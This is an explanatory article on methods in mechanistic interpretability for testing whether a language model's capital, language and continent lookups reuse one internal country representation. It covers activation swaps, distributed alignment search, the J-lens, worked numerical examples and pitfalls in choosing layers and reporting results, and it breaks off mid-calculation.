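# Testing whether several computations in a neural network reuse one internal representation

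## What counts as reuse of one representation

A neural network that answers questions computes intermediate results, each represented by a pattern of activity inside the network. If several later computations depend on the same pattern, researchers call it a shared or reused representation. Alternatively, each later computation may depend on a separate pattern, so that the network represents the same content several times. The tests that distinguish these cases come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains how a network's internals cause its outputs.

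A language model given the prompt "The capital of the country that won the 2018 men's football World Cup is" presumably infers France, which the prompt doesn't name, and then looks up Paris. The same clue can be used in prompts for the country's main language and its continent. Across the three prompts, the same content, France, has three roles: giving the capital, the language and the continent. A role is what a particular downstream computation does with the content. Does the lookup of the capital depend on the same internal "France" as the lookup of the language?

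Anyone who wants to edit or monitor the model needs to know whether all three roles use one encoding. If they do, a single edit changes all three answers, whereas with separate copies the same edit might leave a model that names Beijing as the capital and French as the language. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect sharing, since a common format would let a network write an intermediate result once for many later processes to read. The paper calls this broadcast, a term from global workspace theory, which explains conscious access in the brain in a similar way. But next-word training doesn't require sharing, and a large network could just as well learn three unconnected lookups.

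### The parts of the model and the interventions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of processing steps called layers, each with its own learned weights. An activation is the set of numbers that part of the network produces for a given input. The most important activation here is the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feedforward block transforms the vector at each position separately. In the example, the clue comes before the position where the model must answer, so attention heads have to move information between the two positions. That information could be the country or a fact that earlier layers have already looked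 up.

A code is the pattern of activity that a researcher proposes as the carrier of the content, such as a direction in the residual stream, a subspace or a set of features. Saying that a computation "reads" the code means only that changing the code changes the computation's result. A route is the chain of components through which the code reaches one downstream computation.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict a label, such as the country. It doesn't change the model, but the other tools change activations during a run. Ablation removes a component or a code by setting it to zero, to its average or to a neutral value. Activation patching copies an activation from one run, the donor, into another, the base, and lets the base run continue. A swap replaces the value held in the code, such as France with China, and leaves the rest of the activation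 unchanged.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this operation as an interchange intervention. One runs the network on a source input, records the values of chosen variables, and then runs the network on a base input with those variables fixed at the recorded values. In the paper's example, a small network receives two pairs of shapes and must output True if both pairs match or both pairs differ. The base input has a matching pair followed by a differing pair, and the source input has a differing pair followed by a matching pair, so the network outputs False for each. Inserting the source's value for "the second pair matches" into the base run changes the output to True. Neither original run gave that answer, so the intervention can't have worked by copying the source's output. A later step must have combined the inserted value with the base run's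 value for whether the first pair matches. The same logic applies to the France case. If the donor prompt asks for the capital of China and the base prompt asks for the language of France, a successful swap of the country yields Chinese, whereas the original runs yield Beijing and French.

A network rarely represents a piece of information in a few dedicated neurons, so Geiger and colleagues also define a distributed version of the interchange intervention. It converts the activation to new coordinates, exchanges values there and converts back. In practice, the conversion is often a rotation.

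Patching a whole vector is riskier because it also transfers everything else in the vector. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), for example, the tasks share a first step, finding the antonym of a word, and differ in the second, translating the antonym into Spanish or German. The experimenters patched an intermediate representation from a run on one task (the donor) into a run on the other (the base). If the antonym representation is reused, the patch should favor the donor's antonym in the base run's language. That answer rose by 0.20 on average on the study's measure, but the donor run's own answer rose by 0.24, so it is unclear whether the patch carried only the antonym or some of the donor's task as well.

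### Three claims about sharing

Papers use the word "shared" for claims that need different evidence. One such claim is that many inputs lead to one code. For example, the World Cup clue, the name "France" and a sentence about the Seine might all produce the same direction in the residual stream. Much of the work on multilingual models supports a claim of this form. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) locates the internal structure behind a grammatical phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement, in one language and then intervenes on the same structure in another. It finds that the models use common mechanisms for each phenomenon across fifteen languages and four models. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes a stricter test. Experimenters use only examples from other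 languages to build an edit that swaps one function for another, then apply it in the language they left out. If the edit works there, the code for the function carries over between contexts. Such tests vary the inputs that lead to the code, but they don't by themselves vary what the model later does with it. A "France" code that every clue activates might still be used only for the capital lookup.

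Another claim is that several tasks use the same component. An attention head that copies information from the clue to the end of the prompt may take part in all three of the France prompts and still carry different content in each. The residual stream is the extreme case, because every computation in the model goes through it, whether or not the computations share a code. Tasks can also share a code without sharing a component, since different heads can read the same code. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of ideas about representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, makes the corresponding point about brains, that a group of neurons may take part in many functions and many groups may take part in one function.

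The claim at issue here is that several roles read the same code. A definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, makes it precise with a small extension. Write *z* for an intermediate activation, *g*(*z*) for the value that a simple function *g* reads out of it (here, the country), and *f*₂ for the rest of the network. Li and colleagues count a representation as causal if some aspect *h* of the output depends on *z* through that value:

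*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *φ*(*g*(*z*))

For reuse, the equation has to hold once for each role *r*:

*h*ᵣ(*f*₂(*z*)) = *φ*ᵣ(*g*(*z*)), for *r* = capital, language, continent

The functions *φ*ᵣ differ because looking up a capital is a different operation from looking up a language, but the readout *g* must be the same for every role. If the model keeps separate copies, each role needs its own *g*ᵣ. Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately.

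Two lookups with a common *g* may still read different instances of the representation. The model might write the France direction at two token positions, with the capital lookup reading one and the language lookup reading the other. The lookups then share a format but not an instance. A swap at every position at once changes both instances, so it doesn't distinguish this case from one where both lookups read the same instance. An experimenter has to intervene at one position at a time to separate the two cases.

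### Four hypotheses and their predictions

*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways a network might supply content to its later operations.

- **One shared code.** The model forms a single encoding of France without regard to the question that will follow. The question matters only at the stage where a later computation reads the code.
- **Separate copies.** The capital lookup has its own encoding of France, and so do the language lookup and the continent lookup. Ma and colleagues call this arrangement Local.
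- **Mixture.** A common code exists alongside private ones, and the roles draw on them in different proportions.
- **Distributed content.** Many components each hold part of the information, and there is no common bottleneck through which it must pass.

Suppose a researcher finds a candidate code for France on the capital prompts and then intervenes on it. The definitions lead to the following predictions.

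| Hypothesis | Swap France for China in the code | Remove the code at its source | Block the code's route to the language role |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared code | All three answers change to China's | All three roles fail | The language role fails; capital and continent survive |
| Separate copies | Only the capital changes | Only the capital role fails | Nothing changes, because the language role reads another copy |
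| Mixture | All three answers move towards China's, by different amounts | All three roles get worse; those with a strong private copy lose least | The language role gets worse but keeps what its private copy supplies |
| Distributed content | Small changes, scattered over the roles | Small losses, which grow as the researcher removes more components | Little change, because no single route carries the content |

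The first column already has some support in real models. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap of France for China in several prompts, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that interventions on intermediate concepts can influence several aspects of the later reasoning in models that process images as well as text. A swap can wrongly suggest reuse, though, if the direction it uses happens to overlap with several private copies.

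Removal and blocking are most informative together. If removing the code makes all three roles fail, the roles may share the code, or the ablation may have broken the model. If blocking one route damages the language role but spares the other two, that is evidence against general breakage, and it shows that the routes separate somewhere after the code. Blocking alone is weak evidence of sharing, because it would cause the same selective damage if the language role used its own private copy and no code were shared.

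The removal has to come after the model has formed the code and before the routes to the roles divide, and that point has to be found by experiment. Deleting the words "World Cup" from the prompt would be too early. It would ruin all three answers under every hypothesis, since even separate copies derive from the same clue. Li and colleagues point out that in transformers, several layers may read and write the same content in the residual stream, so an effective intervention may have to cover more than one layer.

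A missing effect is harder to interpret than a present one. Ma and colleagues warn that when a researcher blocks one route, redundant routes can compensate. A language role that survives the block may have its own copy of the representation, or it may have received the shared one by a second path. In addition to examining the pattern of damage, they formally compare the four hypotheses by how compactly each accounts for the model's later responses.

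A role might also make no use of the inferred content. If the prompt had mentioned the Eiffel Tower, the model could have gone directly from the tower to Paris, where it stands, without using France. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* found signs of both kinds of processing. In some instances the intermediate value was clearly readable inside the model, while in others it hardly appeared, as though the model had gone directly from input to answer. Patching had weaker effects in the direct cases. A researcher who included many prompts like the Eiffel Tower one would find that the capital role still works after the France code is removed, and might wrongly conclude that the role has a private copy.

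### Usable and used information

A linear probe that decodes "France" from the residual stream can't distinguish the four hypotheses, because it can succeed under all of them. It may detect the shared code, any one of the separate copies, or a blend. It can also decode content distributed across components, because the components add their outputs into one vector and the probe takes a weighted sum of that vector's entries. Training the probe on capital prompts and testing it on language prompts is a better experiment, but success would show only that the same pattern is present in both, not that either lookup depends on it.

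Li and colleagues describe how a probe can decode content that the network doesn't use. In their example, the activation *z* has two parts, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂. The content is in *Z*₁, but the rest of the network takes its input only from *Z*₂. A probe on the whole activation finds the content even though the content has no effect on the rest of the network. They consider this a practical risk as well as a theoretical one, because in a high-dimensional space some linear map will probably pick out some simple fact about the world whether or not the network uses it.

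More recordings of ordinary prompts wouldn't help identify the right *g*. The copies of the content almost always agree on these prompts, so the readout from the capital's copy predicts the language answer as well as the readout from the language's own copy, and every candidate *g* satisfies the equations for all three roles. The candidates can be told apart only on activations where the copies disagree, with France in one and China in another. Ordinary prompts seldom produce such activations, but researchers can create them with a swap.

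To describe this gap, Baker and colleagues separate four properties that an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the format is usable, and the system uses it. The signal that leaves the retina carries useful information about which object a person is looking at, but it needs much more processing before it is in a usable format. Linear decoding is evidence about format. Showing that the system uses the state takes an intervention, because use means having a causal effect on later processing. They also note that the "user" of a representation can be a subsystem rather than the whole agent. In the France example, each lookup counts as a user, so evidence that one lookup uses the representation is only weak evidence that the others do.

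An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that the information a model could use for a task can differ greatly from the information it does use. They gave the model short prose passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, with one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or judge whether the passage switches language partway through. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for each vocabulary word that makes the model more likely to say that word. The lens detected "Spanish" at comparable rates in all four tasks. They then swapped Spanish for French along those directions. Over eight passages, the named language and the dependent answers changed on essentially every trial, for example from García Márquez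 to Victor Hugo. The continuations stayed in fluent Spanish, and the model still detected an inserted French sentence.

A probe would have found no difference between the tasks. The swap covered the question's tokens, so the continuation may have depended on the passage itself, or on an encoding of Spanish outside the J-lens directions. Either way, the encoding the experimenters swapped served two of the roles and made almost no difference to the other two.

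## Choosing the roles, the prompts and a candidate code

A test of reuse needs at least two roles that depend on the same content, perform different operations on it and give different answers. If the answers were the same, a swap could give the expected results without changing the content. For example, the correct completion of both "The main language of France is" and "The adjective for someone from France is" is "French", and for Japan both completions are "Japanese". If the candidate code were only a direction that makes the model say "French", replacing it with the "Japanese" direction would give the expected result in both prompts, even though the two roles share only an output word. Using capital and language as the roles avoids this problem because their answers are different words.

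The replacement country should also change the right answer for every role. Replacing France with Japan does this, but replacing France with Germany can't test the continent or currency role, because the right answers remain Europe and the euro.

Gurnee and colleagues used countries, months, animals and number words, with four functions for each category. Each category had four members, which gives twelve ordered pairs per function and 192 trials across the sixteen functions. Testing several categories is useful because a code that works for countries may not have a counterpart for numbers.

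Their country prompts contained the word "France". Naming the country guarantees that the model has the content and shows where it enters. But in the earliest layers, the activation at that position holds little more than the word itself, so replacing it amounts to rewriting the prompt and can't distinguish between the hypotheses. If the prompt gives a clue instead of the name, the model has to infer the country, and the experimenter can look for a code that wasn't in the input.

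### A prompt table for the France example

The base clue can be "Consider the country that won the 2018 men's football World Cup." Japan won the women's tournament in 2011, so the donor clue differs from it only in the year and the word "women's". Each prompt continues with one of these endings:

| Role | Ending | Base answer | Donor answer | Expected after swapping the country | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
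| Capital | Its capital is | Paris | Tokyo | Tokyo | Finding the code |
| Language | Its main language is | French | Japanese | Japanese | Held-out test |
| Continent | Its continent is | Europe | Asia | Asia | Held-out test |
| Currency | Its currency is the | euro | yen | yen | Held-out test |
| Host | The host of that tournament was | Russia | Germany | Russia | Role that doesn't need the winner |

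The host role uses the same clue and also requires the model to infer a country, but not the winner. If the swap changes the answer from "Russia" to "Japan", it pushes the model towards saying "Japan" whatever the question. If the answer becomes "Germany", the intervention has changed the tournament as well as the winner. With an easier control, such as asking which sport the clue mentions, almost any intervention would leave the answer unchanged because it is in the prompt.

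Matched wording lets the experimenter copy an activation from one prompt to the same position in the other. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) did this in *MicroLens* with Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each residual-stream vector. They built each donor prompt by replacing only the entity's name, so the prompts lined up token by token. They kept only items that the model answered correctly. A role test needs this filter for both countries in every role, because if the model gets Japan's currency wrong, a failed currency swap is no evidence about the code.

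The clue comes before the question, so the question can't affect the activations on the clue. Each country needs several unrelated clues, because with only one, a method could learn the code for "2018" and "men's" instead of the code for France. The experimenter keeps some of these clues for the test.

### Directions from labeled activations

The simplest candidate code is a difference of means. At a chosen layer and position, the experimenter averages the activations for prompts about France and subtracts the average for all countries:

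*d*(France) = mean of *h* over France prompts − mean of *h* over all prompts

This assumes that the content adds a roughly constant vector to the activation and that everything else averages out. The second assumption fails when something else varies with the country. If all the prompts ask for the capital, the average for France also contains whatever the model computes about Paris. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, warns more generally that a direction from contrasting examples may mix the target with correlated differences between them. For a similar construction, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that implied the same content through different cues and asked different questions about it.

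Using a trained linear probe assumes that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can separate the countries. Training selects the weights only for prediction, so they can be poorly suited to editing the activation. Suppose one entry contains a country signal plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, with weights (1, −1), because this cancels the noise. A swap along those weights would alter both entries, even though only the first contains the country signal. The difference of means would point along (1, 0), so a swap along it would correctly alter only the first entry. Either method may also pick out content that the model never uses.

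### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a code by trying swaps and adjusting the code until the answers match the predictions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to replace a brute-force search over sets of neurons. The experimenter begins with a simple causal model, here "clue determines country, and country plus question determines answer", which predicts the result of every swap. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the hypothesis about the algorithm comes before the search for its location.

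The code is a subspace, which a matrix *R* describes. Its columns are orthonormal: each has length one and is at right angles to the others. The swap is

*h*′ = *h*(base) + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*(donor) − *R*ᵀ*h*(base))

Multiplying an activation by *R*ᵀ gives its coordinates in the subspace. The bracket is the difference between the donor's coordinates and the base's, and *R* turns that difference back into a change in the activation. The part of the base activation at right angles to the subspace stays the same. Gradient descent then adjusts *R* to make the predicted answers more likely, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect.

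A toy network from the paper shows why the choice of coordinates matters. It takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and must output True only when both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The output is True if *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the donor, the hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Transferring the donor's first input should give True, since both inputs would then be 1. Copying the first neuron leaves the output False, because 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54. Suppose instead that *R* is the single column (0.94, 0.34). The component along *R* is 0 for the base and 1 for the donor, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base activation. The result is (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the output is True. The network holds the first input as a separate variable, in a direction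 that runs across both neurons.

DAS assumes that the experimenter's causal model is right and that the variable occupies a linear subspace of a chosen size. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents Boundless DAS, which removes the need to choose the size by hand by learning a mask, with values between 0 and 1, that determines how many of the rotated dimensions are swapped. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form of DAS that replaces the rotation with any learnable invertible function and includes a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behavior.

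High accuracy doesn't show what the subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two tasks. In the matching-pairs task from the earlier example, the network represented "this pair matches" in a form that they couldn't break down into the individual items. In the other task, which depended on whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", the apparent entailment variable split into two representations of word identity. A claim of reuse would be wrong in the same way if the "country" subspace consisted of two separate copies of France, one for the capital lookup and one for the language lookup.

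### The J-lens and the J-space

The J-lens requires no labels and no prompts about countries. It starts from the effect that a small change in an activation has on the model's final layer. Write *h*ₗ(*t*) for the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*, and *z*(*t*′) for the final-layer residual stream at position *t*′. The Jacobian ∂*z*(*t*′)/∂*h*ₗ(*t*) is a matrix that gives the change in each entry of *z* for a small change in each entry of *h*. Gurnee and colleagues average it:

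*J*ₗ = E[∂*z*(*t*′)/∂*h*ₗ(*t*)], over prompts, positions *t*, and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

The corpus was one thousand sequences of 128 tokens that resembled pretraining text. The Jacobian on a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with its use of the content in that context, and averaging over the corpus keeps the general part.

The model's unembedding matrix *W*ᵤ turns the final-layer vector into a score for each vocabulary word. If *u*(*w*) is the row for word *w*, written as a column, then

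*v*(*w*) = *J*ₗᵀ*u*(*w*)

is the direction at layer *l* that, on average, most raises the word's score now or later. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the direction out more fully, with the learned gain of the final normalization step between *J*ₗᵀ and *u*(*w*). Published directions may or may not include this factor. To read an activation, the lens applies *J*ₗ, then the final normalization and *W*ᵤ, and ranks the words by score.

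Replacing *J*ₗ with the identity matrix gives an older method, the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. The two methods give different directions for the same word. Zahedi and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.06 between them at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, where 1 would mean the same direction. They found that the logit lens's direction is better for setting what a position outputs, while the J-lens's is better for changing what later positions read, which is what a test of reuse needs.

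The J-lens assumes that one average linear map summarizes all the later layers fairly well. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout and identifies two reasons they can differ: nonlinear processing and non-Gaussian activations.

The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so the word directions together may span the whole space, and an activation has many possible decompositions into them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore admit only sparse, nonnegative ones:

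*h* ≈ *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ, with every *a*ᵢ ≥ 0 and *k* usually no more than 25

The J-space is the set of all points that such a sum can reach exactly. Each choice of *k* directions generates a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones, so it isn't a linear subspace despite its name. An algorithm called gradient pursuit finds the component of an activation that lies in the J-space by searching for a small set of word directions that reconstructs the activation well. The number of directions was set to 25 because, beyond about that number, adding another word direction typically improved the reconstruction less than adding a random direction did.

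A concept can rank high in the lens without being in the J-space. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's rank and its coefficient in the sparse decomposition, and the coefficient was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. A claim that "France is in the J-space" should therefore include the measurement that supports it.

### A coordinate swap with small numbers

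A J-lens swap needs only the two word directions, without the sparse decomposition. Gurnee and colleagues put them side by side in a matrix *V* = [*v*(France) *v*(Japan)] and compute

*c* = *V*⁺*h*

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(*σ*(*c*) − *c*)

Here *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*. Multiplying *h* by *V*⁺ gives the amount of each direction needed to reproduce the part of *h* that lies in the plane spanned by the two directions. The operation *σ* swaps the two entries of *c*.

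Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions, with

*v*(France) = (1, 0, 0)

*v*(Japan) = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

*h* = (3.3, 0.4, 2)

The coordinates are *c* = (3, 0.5), because 3 times the France direction plus 0.5 times the Japan direction gives (3.3, 0.4, 0). Exchanging them gives (0.5, 3). The new activation is 0.5 times the France direction plus 3 times the Japan direction plus the untouched remainder (0, 0, 2):

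*h*′ = (2.3, 2.4, 2)

The pseudoinverse matters because the directions overlap. Dot products with *h* would give 3.3 for France and 2.3 for Japan, but Japan's value is high only because its direction partly coincides with France's. If the experimenter had moved the activation by the difference between the dot products, subtracting 1 along France and adding 1 along Japan, the result would have been (2.9, 1.2, 2). Its France coordinate, 2, would still be larger than its Japan coordinate, 1.5.

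Researchers can also multiply the change by a strength *α*. With *α* = 2, the coordinates in the example become (−2, 5.5). The model may never produce a negative France coordinate by itself, so a success at double strength is weaker evidence about normal processing. The relative lengths of the two word directions also affect the result, since a coordinate of 3 makes a larger change along a longer vector.

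Zahedi and colleagues use the same name for a different formula. They scale both directions to length one, remove the activation's component along the old word's direction, and add *s* times the size of that component along the new word's direction. They don't first measure how much of the new word is already present. Setting *s* = 2 in their formula is therefore a different intervention from setting *α* = 2 in the formula of Gurnee and colleagues.

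### What the J-lens can miss

The J-lens has no direction for a word that the model splits into several tokens. For "photosynthesis", Gurnee and colleagues got only the fragment "phot". Whether a country name is a single token depends on the model, so the experimenter has to check this before choosing the countries.

They also tested an extension, the template lens, on about 12,700 common words. For each word, a model writes passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. The method averages the activations at the ends of these passages, subtracts the average for all words, and corrects for correlations among the activation's entries. It works for longer words, but it takes a few hundred runs per word and sometimes picks up the coming answer instead of the intermediate content. An experimenter who uses it to find a code for a country has to check that it hasn't confused France with Paris,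 which can also happen with the difference of means.

Single-token words also cause trouble if their meaning depends on context. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced the input word in an antonym or translation task in Gemma by copying in another word's whole activation, the answer changed to match in 80–88% of cases. J-lens swaps succeeded in no more than 1%. In an early layer, the input word's direction ranked only about 200th at that word's position, whereas country names ranked first or second. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. The researchers attribute this to the averaging, which preserves a word's consistent effects, because an ambiguous word has few consistent effects until context selects a sense.

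The J-lens may not show content that the model holds in a form unsuited to verbal output. A failed J-lens swap is therefore weak evidence against a shared code, especially if the lens didn't rank the word highly before the swap.

### The layer and the token position

A direction that works at one layer can fail at the next. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt asking for Russia's capital and replaced the activation at the country's position with the one from a matching prompt about Japan. The model answered "Tokyo" when the swap was made at any layer up to 21, but "Moscow" from layer 22 on. They call this boundary the handoff, because by then later positions have received the information and the country's position no longer matters. A swap can also fail because it is made too early. In an antonym prompt, replacing "undue" with "rural" gave "urban" only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12,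 the J-lens still ranked formatting tokens highest at that position.

Position matters as much. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the lens could read "Texas" both at the city's name and at the position where the model answers. Swapping the state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases. The model didn't use the copy at the answer position, so an experimenter who tested only there would have missed the code.

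Before testing any candidate code, the experimenter can choose where to swap by copying the donor's whole activation on pilot prompts, one layer and position at a time, and noting where the answer changes. The copying results also give a ceiling for the later swaps. For capitals, Zahedi and colleagues reached 99% by copying, against 73% for the best J-lens swap. The experimenter should repeat the copying for every role, because different lookups may receive the country at different layers. If the language lookup receives it at layer 16 and the capital lookup at layer 21, a swap at layer 20 changes only the capital, and one shared code looks like separate copies. The swap therefore has to come before any of the lookups receives the country.

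Other studies fix the layers by convention. Gurnee and colleagues rescale depth from 0 to 100 and find persistent, abstract J-lens content from about 38 to 92. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes its layers from this band, so its own labels can't influence the choice. *U-Space* (2026) reads every model at two-thirds of its depth. These rules prevent selective reporting, but a good layer for reading may be a bad one for a swap. In Gemma, which has 34 layers, two-thirds of the depth falls between layers 22 and 23, just past the handoff at the country's position.

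Using the test data to choose where to intervene can make noise look like an effect. Suppose an intervention has no real effect and yields the target answer by chance in 5% of cases. With 34 layers and 10 positions, the experimenter can try 340 places, testing each on the same 20 country pairs. If the results at different places were independent, at least one place would almost certainly show a success rate of 20% or higher (4 or more out of 20). Results from neighboring layers are correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zahedi and colleagues checked for this bias by choosing the best layer on a random half of their pairs and measuring the success rate on the other half. Over 20 random splits, the success rates changed by no more than 5 percentage points.

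### Separating the fit from the evidence

On capital prompts, France and Paris always occur together, so a difference of means, a probe or DAS can return a direction for Paris, or for a mixture of the two. Swapping France for Japan along that direction then changes the capital by inserting Tokyo directly. If a code was found on capital prompts, using it to change the capital therefore isn't evidence that it represents the country, even with new clues and new countries. The language role is a better test, because inserting Tokyo shouldn't make the model answer "Japanese".

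Fitting on capital and language prompts together doesn't solve the problem. If the model keeps separate copies, DAS can put both in one subspace, and a difference of means can blend them into one direction that overlaps with each. Both roles would then respond to the swap even though they use separate copies. Testing on continent and currency, which weren't used in the fit, would still expose the mistake unless their copies also overlap with the fitted ones. It also helps to change the fitting role. If the representation is shared, a code fitted on language prompts should work for capitals, and vice versa.

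DAS can easily overfit, because a single direction in Gemma's residual stream has 2,559 free parameters and a study may have only a few hundred prompts. The subspace it finds is meant to represent any country, so the experimenter can test it on countries left out of training. A difference of means gives a separate direction for each country, so the experimenter can test each direction only on new clues and new roles.

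The J-lens isn't fitted to any of the roles in the table, but its directions are defined by their effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some connection with verbal report follows from this definition. If a swap changes the country named in the output from France to Japan, that confirms the intervention works but provides little evidence of reuse. That evidence comes mainly from the capital, language, continent and currency roles, provided the experimenter fixed the layer, the position and the swap strength before looking at the answers for those roles.

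## Making the same swap in every role

The basic test of reuse is to replace France with Japan in the candidate representation, in the same way, on prompts about the capital, language, continent and currency. The direction, layers, positions and strength stay fixed. Only the expected answer changes, so the rest of the model has to turn the same inserted value into "Tokyo", "Japanese", "Asia" and "yen". An experimenter who tunes the layer or strength separately for each role has run four different interventions, and each may have acted on a separate copy of the country information.

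### One swap in sixteen functions

Gurnee and colleagues ran this test with the four categories and sixteen functions described earlier. Their country prompts included "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They swapped the J-lens coordinates of two countries at every token position across a band of middle layers. A trial counted as a success only if the right answer for the inserted country became the model's most likely next token.

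The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. At double strength (*α* = 2), it succeeded in 101. The categories differed greatly at normal strength:

| Category | Successes |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 (88%) |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 (35%) |
| Number words | 0 of 48 (0%) |
| All | 76 of 192 (40%) |

The figure for months and animals comes from subtraction. Gurnee and colleagues describe the month swaps as partly successful and the animal swaps as rarely successful.

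When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original word and often ranked the expected new answer somewhat lower. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the swap moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough, which fits the extra successes at double strength. But the model would also keep giving the original answer if the role drew partly on another copy of the content that the swap didn't change. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited and whose writer replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, gives a reason to be careful with stronger edits. A J-lens direction only approximates the one the model uses, so a normal-strength edit may change only part of the concept. A stronger edit compensates for this but also magnifies the error in the direction.

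The swap's success depended strongly on how much of the original concept was present beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues measured this as "workspace loading", the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens direction in a run without intervention. They averaged it over the argument's position (the country, month, animal or number) and the position where the model answers. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

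Part of this relationship follows from the swap formula, because the change in the activation is proportional to the difference between the two coordinates. With the earlier example's coordinates of 3 and 0.5, the swap moves the activation by 2.5 units along each direction. If the coordinates are 0.4 and 0.3, the swap moves it by only 0.1 and will probably have no effect under any hypothesis. A failure at low loading is therefore weak evidence of separate copies. Reporting the size of the change next to each result would let readers distinguish these failures from ones that do suggest separate copies.

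### Why the number words failed

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small integers entirely outside the J-space. Or it may represent them in a form that doesn't line up with the J-lens directions for the corresponding words, in which case the method tested the wrong directions. Under the second explanation, all four number functions might still share a code.

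Another of their experiments shows that swapping number directions can work. They gave the model passages broken into lines and swapped any line length in the forties for the corresponding value in the sixties. In one passage, this changed the model's answer to a question about the line length from "46" to "65". When the question asked for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from "F" to "S". Answers to both questions reliably followed the swap across eleven passages, so one intervention changed the results of two different operations on a number. The swap didn't change where the model broke the line when it continued the text, a task in which number words hardly appeared in the J-lens.

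This counts against the idea that the model never uses J-lens directions for numbers. It leaves open the case of small integers, because the line lengths were two-digit numbers and entered the J-space only when they were needed to answer the question. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests why a model might treat concepts differently. A shared direction is useful when many circuits produce and read a concept. But if only one circuit reads it, and only when one other circuit has produced it, the two can use a private format. A lens built from average effects over many contexts would tend to miss that format.

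Word order affects what the successful country swaps show. In "France is on the continent of", the name comes before the question. In "The capital of France is", the model has already read "capital" when it reaches the name, so it could encode France in a form specific to capitals. A swap that works in both prompts doesn't show that the model would have encoded France the same way before it knew the question. Prompts that put the clue before the question, such as those about the World Cup winner, avoid this ambiguity.

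### What a pooled success rate hides

The overall rate of 40% describes none of the categories well. Even within one category, a pooled rate can conceal the pattern that matters most for reuse. Take three invented results for twelve country pairs in four roles, each with 24 successes in 48 trials:

| Pattern of successes | Capital | Language | Continent | Currency | Pairs that succeed in all four |
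|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same six pairs succeed in every role | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Six pairs succeed for capital and language, the other six for continent and currency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All twelve pairs succeed for capital and language, none for the rest | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the same six pairs succeed in every role (top row), the result fits one shared code that the swap changes properly for only half of the pairs. If capital and language always succeed while continent and currency never do (bottom row), the swapped code probably serves only two of the roles. The split into two groups of six (middle row) is hard to reconcile with one code. Reporting a success rate for each role would reveal the pattern in the bottom row but would not distinguish the middle row from the top one, because their rates are the same.

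If the roles reuse one representation, a given pair will tend to succeed or fail in several roles together, because all the roles receive the same inserted value. The analyst should therefore report joint success, the proportion of pairs for which the model gives the expected answer in every role. Ma and colleagues apply a similar standard to transplanted codes, scoring them jointly on whether the target answer is correct, the change stays local and copying still works.

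Joint success has to be compared with what the separate rates would produce by themselves. As an illustration, suppose that each of four roles succeeds for 80% of pairs. If success in one role is unrelated to success in another, all four succeed for

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

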